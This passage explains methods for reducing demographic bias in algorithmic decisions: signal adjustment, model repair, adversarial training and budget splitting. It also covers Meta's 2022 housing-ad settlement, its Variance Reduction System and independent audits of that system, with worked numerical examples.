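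Sapieżyński and colleagues audited both tools from outside and found that the demographic bias persisted, according to Imana and colleagues' summary. This is unsurprising given redundant encoding. Suppose half of men and a tenth of women follow football pages, and an advertiser uploads a customer list that is 80% male. About 42% of the people on the list will follow football pages, compared with 30% of all users if there are equal numbers of men and women. A tool that uses this difference to select only football followers will build an audience that is 83% male, without any data on sex.

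In *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing employment and credit advertisers* (2022), Facebook's owner, Meta, called the tool "an early way to address concerns" and announced that advertisers could no longer create such audiences from August 2022. Advertisers lost a way of finding likely customers, but the change did not affect how the platform chose which people in a targeted audience saw an advert. A housing advert aimed at everyone in a city could therefore still reach a skewed audience.

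### Adjusting a signal instead of deleting it

Deleting a proxy also deletes any legitimate information it carried. Sharma gives the example of a lender that uses the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age, since someone with 45 years of credit history can't be 30. The lender could cap the figure at, say, 15 years, which would still separate new borrowers from experienced ones without picking out the oldest.

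Sharma's feature adjuster is a general version of this idea. It adds a correction to the signal $x$ for each person, calculated from that person's other data $o$:

$$x_{\text{adj}} = x + g(o)$$

A neural network or a set of decision trees learns the correction $g$ by minimising

$$M^2 + \lambda \times \text{average of } g(o)^2,$$

where $M$ approximates the highest share of group members in any region of the adjusted signal, the quantity used in Sharma's threshold test. The second term discourages large corrections, and a smaller $\lambda$ allows more of them. The share in a region jumps when someone crosses its boundary, which makes it hard to minimise, so the method counts each person partly in several neighbouring regions. Training requires data on group membership, but using the finished adjuster doesn't.

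Sharma tested the adjuster on the Californian census data in which low education was a proxy for belonging to "some other race". The task was to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. The table compares the adjuster with deleting the education variable and with adding random noise to it.

| Version of the education signal | Highest share of the group in any region | Gain in AUC over deleting it |
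|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Moderate noise | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Heavy noise | 19.5% | −0.0003 |
| Neural network, small corrections | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Neural network, medium corrections | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Neural network, large corrections | 14.0% | 0.0052 |

With medium corrections, the signal kept 77% of its predictive value, and the group's highest share fell most of the way to its overall share of 11.7%. Adding noise did much worse because it blurs useful and revealing information alike. On artificial data with a strong proxy that was also a good predictor, the adjusted signals kept 68% to 90% of their value. When the signal was a poor predictor, the figure ranged from 21% to 137%, mostly because percentages of a tiny gain are unstable.

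But the adjuster hides less than one might infer from these figures. The lender's model still receives the other data, and the correction depends only on those data. A flexible enough model could therefore learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original signal, since $x = x_{\text{adj}} - g(o)$. Together, the inputs contain exactly as much information about the group as before, which may be one reason accuracy holds up so well. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with single signals and that several together could still reveal the group.

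The tests also measured proxy capacity and accuracy, not the gap between groups in predicted income. A lender could use an adjusted signal to pass the threshold test and still approve the same people as before.

Sharma suggests extending the approach to chatbots. A classifier would flag messages whose wording reveals the writer's group, and a second system would rewrite them, for example in a standard dialect, before they reached the chatbot. Researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves the meaning.

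### Repairing a trained model

Datta and colleagues repair the trained model itself. Their software searches the model for proxy use, a human expert judges which instances are unacceptable, and a repair algorithm removes those. They have proved that the algorithm removes every violation that the search finds and the expert rejects. A company can use it on a model it already has, without training a new one.

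A simple way to repair a step is to replace its result with a constant. In the masked lending rule described earlier, a bank approved very interested applicants in white zip codes and less interested ones in Black zip codes. If the step that checks for a Black zip code always returns "no", the bank approves very interested applicants everywhere, so Black applicants who want loans can now get them. An audit that compared only approval rates would show no improvement, because the rates are 50% for both groups before and after the repair.

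The effect of the repair depends on the constant chosen. Under the redlining rule, the bank approves everyone if the step always returns "no" and nobody if it always returns "yes". Always returning "yes" closes the gap by refusing white applicants without helping Black ones, which is an extreme case of levelling down.

### Training with group data, then averaging it out

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a method that seems to contradict fairness through unawareness. A company includes group membership when it trains the model, so that other signals don't stand in for it. When the model makes predictions, the company gives everyone the same average value for group membership.

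In the earlier lending example, living in one district added one percentage point to an applicant's risk of default, and belonging to a minority added five. A model without group data added three points for living in the district, because the minority made up 60% of applicants there and 20% elsewhere.

A model trained with group data would separate the one-point effect of living in the district from the five-point effect of belonging to the minority. If half of all applicants live in the district, the minority makes up 40% of the total, so the lender would add $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ points to everyone's score and one more for living in the district. The table shows the scores in percentage points above the true risk of a majority applicant outside the district.

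| Model | Outside the district | Inside the district | Average for the minority | Average for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group data | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.25 | 2.0 |
| Group data averaged out | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.33 |

The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 1.25 points to 0.42. The lender could argue that the remaining gap is legitimate, because it comes from the district's own effect on risk. But the new model underestimates average risk in the district by one point and overestimates it elsewhere by one point, whereas the model without group data got both averages right.

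Everyone with the same address gets the same score, so the lender doesn't treat two otherwise identical applicants differently by race. But the method relies on the model separating the two effects correctly. If the district's records overstate defaults for everyone who lives there, the lender will mistake that error for a real effect of the district.

### Adversarial training

Recommender systems usually summarise each user's history as a long list of numbers and choose items from that summary. Adversarial training tries to remove group information from the summary by setting two models against each other. One recommends items, and the other, the adversary, tries to predict the user's group from the summary. The designers train the first model to minimise

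$$L_{\text{recommendation}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}},$$

where each $L$ measures a model's errors. The recommender therefore does better when its suggestions are good and the adversary's guesses are bad. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding the group.

Training against an adversary removes only the group information that the adversary can detect. If it can detect only linear relationships, the summary may still contain group information in a more complicated pattern that a stronger model could find. Designers should therefore test the finished summary with a new classifier not used in training, preferably of a different type.

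Hiding the group can also make recommendations worse for its members. If women watch more programmes about pregnancy, a summary with no information about sex can't fully reflect that interest. Removing only some of the group information may work better, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* found in some tests. Similarly, when developers adjust a chatbot's internal activity to remove the effect of race, they can also disturb useful tailoring by age.

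### How hiding group data can hurt the group

Some methods use group data in training to push a model towards equal outcomes, but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, argue that this can harm some members of the group it is meant to help. A model trained to favour women without gender as an input will instead favour people with traits or behaviour more common among women, so women who lack them can lose out.

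Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the employer's model shortlists 40 women and 60 men, but the employer wants 50 of each. Career breaks are more common among the women, so a model that isn't given the applicants' sex adds points for a career break until it shortlists 50 of each. The figures are invented but are what one would expect if each group's scores followed a bell curve.

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted originally | With points for a career break | With points for being a woman |
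|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a career break | 60 | 24 | 39 | 30 |
| Women without one | 40 | 16 | 11 | 20 |
| Men with a career break | 10 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Men without one | 90 | 54 | 42 | 45 |

Both changes meet the target. But the model that doesn't use sex as an input shortlists fewer women without a career break than it did originally, and more men with one. The model that does use sex shortlists more women from both groups, those with a career break and those without.

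This is a good argument against assuming that a blind model is fairer, though it doesn't solve the employer's legal problem. Adding points for being a woman is open, direct discrimination against men, which the law usually forbids. The clinic schedule that eliminated the racial gap in waiting times also depended on knowing patients' race. The objection is weaker against Pope and Sydnor's method, which reduces the weight on stand-ins instead of rewarding them to reach a target.

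### The 2022 settlement with Meta

The most important real-world test of mitigation began in June 2022, when the US government sued Meta. It alleged that Meta had broken the Fair Housing Act by letting housing advertisers target protected groups, building lookalike audiences and using protected characteristics in ad delivery. The government alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta settled at once. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build a system to reduce skew in the delivery of housing adverts. If the system was inadequate, the case would go to court.

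Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for American housing adverts in January 2023. Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta would extend the system to employment and credit adverts. Meta did so that October, although the settlement didn't require it.

The system compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the adverts of any kind that Meta showed to the target audience in the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of the advert in question. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

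$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |\text{eligible}_g - \text{delivery}_g|$$

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men get 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for the shares of views to match the eligible ratios. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users state themselves, and for race, which it estimates with BISG.

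The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing adverts whose variance is below a threshold:

| Variance | Adverts with 300 or more views | Adverts with 1,000 or more views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Once an advert has enough views, the system regularly measures its variance and multiplies the advertiser's bids to win more auctions for one group or fewer for another. The component that decides whether to raise or lower a bid uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user to predict which change would bring the shares closer together. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race.

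So Meta's remedy relies on the same redundant encoding that helps cause the problem. If the summary contained no information about sex or race, the system couldn't determine whose bids to raise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the system, if it works, has the same effect as using those characteristics directly.

### Three ways to reach zero variance

The earlier auction example shows why low variance doesn't guarantee that more people see an advert. A job advert was worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 2 cents when shown to a woman, so it won 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. The table shows the results of 1,000 auctions for each sex after different changes to the bids, again ignoring the quality score.

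| Change to bids | Views by men | Views by women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Raise bids for women by half | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Cut bids for men by a third | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Cut bids for men by a sixth and raise bids for women by a quarter | 500 | 500 | 0 |

All three changes would satisfy the settlement equally well. The first costs the advertiser more, and the second is levelling down, since women gain nothing. The settlement doesn't require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

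Imana and colleagues identify two other weaknesses in the terms. The variance counts views instead of people, so an advert that 100 men each saw once and one woman saw 100 times would have zero variance by sex. Coverage gives equal weight to every advert with enough views, so Meta could meet its targets while exempting the biggest campaigns. In a sample of almost 33,000 political adverts from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the views. None of this is evidence that Meta exempted any campaigns.

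Guidehouse, an outside consultancy, verified that Meta met the targets. But Meta paid for the review and supplied the totals it used, and Guidehouse ran no test adverts and received no data on costs.

### What happened when researchers tested the system

To test the system independently, Imana and colleagues ran identical adverts with and without it, turning it on by labelling an advert as housing. None of the six adverts they used was actually for housing, because Meta could reject a real housing advert without the label. They included adverts for a hair product aimed at Black women, golf and two universities. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records and balanced by race and sex. They ran each pair three times for race and three times for sex, giving 36 pairs in total.

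The system clearly reduced racial skew. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. The variance by sex was smaller to begin with, at below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average result of the adverts that used the system. This makes those adverts look close to the target almost by definition. The results are still good evidence that the system reduces skew, because adverts for golf and hair products reached similar audiences when it was on and very different ones when it was off.

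Turning the system on also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person by 12.0%. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert in four of six tests, and in another, one group saw much less of it without a matching increase for the other. A housing charity with a fixed budget might therefore get a more balanced audience by informing fewer Black people and fewer white people.

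The voluntary extension worked much less well. The table shows the share of Black users in the hair product's audience for each way the researchers labelled it.

| Label | Black share of views |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 65% |
| Employment or credit | 55% to 60% |
| Housing | 43% to 44% |

This comparison used only one product and three audiences, but the difference between the labels is large. Meta's legal obligation covered only housing, and the system had a strong effect only there. Most of the evidence of skew by sex concerned job adverts, as did the Dutch and French decisions against Meta.

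### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried the much simpler method of dividing a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the results with one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The levelling down therefore resulted from how Meta built its system, and other ways of balancing an audience could avoid it.

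Most advertisers couldn't copy this method because they don't know their audience's race, and Meta doesn't let them target housing, job or credit adverts by sex. Meta could split budgets for them, using the race estimates it already makes. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal views if one group costs more to reach.

Corpus and Koenecke found this problem when they split the budget of the state agency advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. Google also labels some users' gender as unknown. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, and a campaign aimed only at men or only at women leaves them out. Google doesn't let advertisers target them separately, so the researchers ran one campaign for men and one for women, and alternated between grouping the unknown users with the men and with the women for six weeks in early 2025.

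The table shows men's share of views among users whose gender Google had inferred. The agency was aiming for 50%.

| Goal of the campaign | One campaign for everyone, 2024 | Split, with unknown users | Split, without unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Further activity on the website | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Splitting the budget equally between men and women worked moderately well for the clicks campaign when users of unknown gender were left out. The agency spent 49.9% of the budget on men, but men accounted for 52.2% of the views, so each view by a woman cost about 10% more than a view by a man. The agency could have corrected for this by spending about 52% of the budget on women, assuming prices stayed the same. In the other campaign, which had been close to balanced, equal spending created a new skew towards men.

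Including unknown users meant that no one was excluded, but it barely changed the skew. The 99% interval for the 54.7% figure runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the result is consistent with no improvement. Corpus and Koenecke call this arrangement a useful middle ground, which describes its cost better than its effect on skew. Views were cheapest in the original campaign, more expensive in the split that included unknown users, and most expensive in the split that didn't. The original campaign ran at a different time of year, which could explain some of the difference in cost and skew.

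The two studies' findings on cost are compatible because they compare splitting with different systems. Splitting was cheaper than Meta's system in one study and more expensive than ordinary delivery in the other.

### After court oversight

Court oversight of Meta's system was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is unclear from public documents whether Meta kept the system running after that date. Corpus and Koenecke's paper, presented at a conference the same week, describes the system as in use. The department's page on the case lists the reviewer's reports only up to December 2024.

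In August 2026, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, part of its advertising rules, still required American advertisers to label housing, employment and financial adverts and to use restricted targeting for them. That rule limits advertisers' choices, but it doesn't show that Meta still adjusts bids to balance the audience, or that it would meet the old targets if it did. Outside researchers could find out by repeating the paired test with and without the housing label. The earlier test cost $40 a pair.

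### Changing the prompt instead of the model

None of these methods would much help the night worker who gets a wind-down prompt three hours into her shift. Her problem is a contextual constraint, and it would remain even if the app had no information about her race or sex and sent everyone the same number of prompts. To fix it, the app has to change what it offers or when it offers it.

The earlier bandit example illustrates what different changes could achieve. Among day workers, who made up 90% of users, a morning message raised activity by 20 percentage points and an evening message by 5. Among night workers, the morning message had no effect and the evening message raised activity by 20 points.

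One option is to set a floor, the minimum amount that each group must gain. If the designers set it at 5 points but don't know anyone's schedule, they can meet it by sending each person the morning message on a random three quarters of days and the evening message on the rest. Another option is to ask people when they work.

| Policy | Gain for day workers | Gain for night workers | Average gain |
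|---|---|---|---|
| Morning message for everyone | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Floor of 5 points, schedules unknown | 16.25 | 5 | 15.1 |
| Ask about schedules and send the better message | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The floor helps night workers but makes day workers worse off, and it lowers the average gain by almost three points. Asking about schedules helps night workers without harming anyone else, but the benefit depends on people answering. If 40% of night workers skip the question and get the morning message by default, the average gain for night workers falls to 12 points, still more than double the floor.

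A floor is still a useful check, and it is safer than a rule that the groups must gain equally, because an app could satisfy that rule, but not a floor, by sending no messages. Designers would need to estimate each group's gain from an experiment and decide what to do when the estimate for a small group was too uncertain to tell whether the app had met the floor.

If users choose the times for prompts, an app doesn't have to infer anything from their schedules. HeartSteps let participants set the times for their suggestions, but its trials compared sending a suggestion with sending none. They didn't compare chosen times with fixed ones, so they don't show how much the choice helped, or whom. People whose rotas change every few weeks would have to keep updating their settings, so an app should make it easy to enter a rota or pause prompts for a shift.

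Some services can offer an equivalent at another time. A sleep app could time its wind-down prompt to the user's next planned sleep rather than to 10 p.m., and a clinic could offer evening appointments to patients who keep missing daytime ones. The alternative has to work about as well as the original. A prompt to stretch during a night shift may not replace a prompt to take a 30-minute walk, even if the app records both as exercise prompts.

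The evidence for these changes is thinner than the evidence for changing ad delivery:

| Change | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about schedules | Shift workers in intensive care reported their work, and physicians chose advice to suit | No comparison group without advice |
| Letting users choose the time | HeartSteps participants set their own times | No comparison with fixed times |
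| An equivalent at other hours | Advice to nap before a night shift, in the intensive-care study | Whether it worked as well as ordinary sleep advice |
| A floor for each group | Clinic schedules that minimised the longest-waiting group's wait | Calculated from records, and concerned waiting rather than health |

Imana and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a similar choice for adverts. Users could turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit adverts while keeping them for everything else. This would stop the platform from predicting that a woman wouldn't want a driving job, but differences in the price of reaching men and women could still skew delivery.

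An app company could test the first two changes cheaply. It could randomly assign new users to receive prompts at fixed times, answer a question about their working hours, or choose their own times. It could then randomly withhold some prompts in all three groups to measure the prompts' benefit. Because shift workers are a minority of users, the company would need to recruit extra ones to learn much about them. It would also need to count people who stopped using the app, since a version that drove shift workers away could otherwise look successful among the users who stayed.
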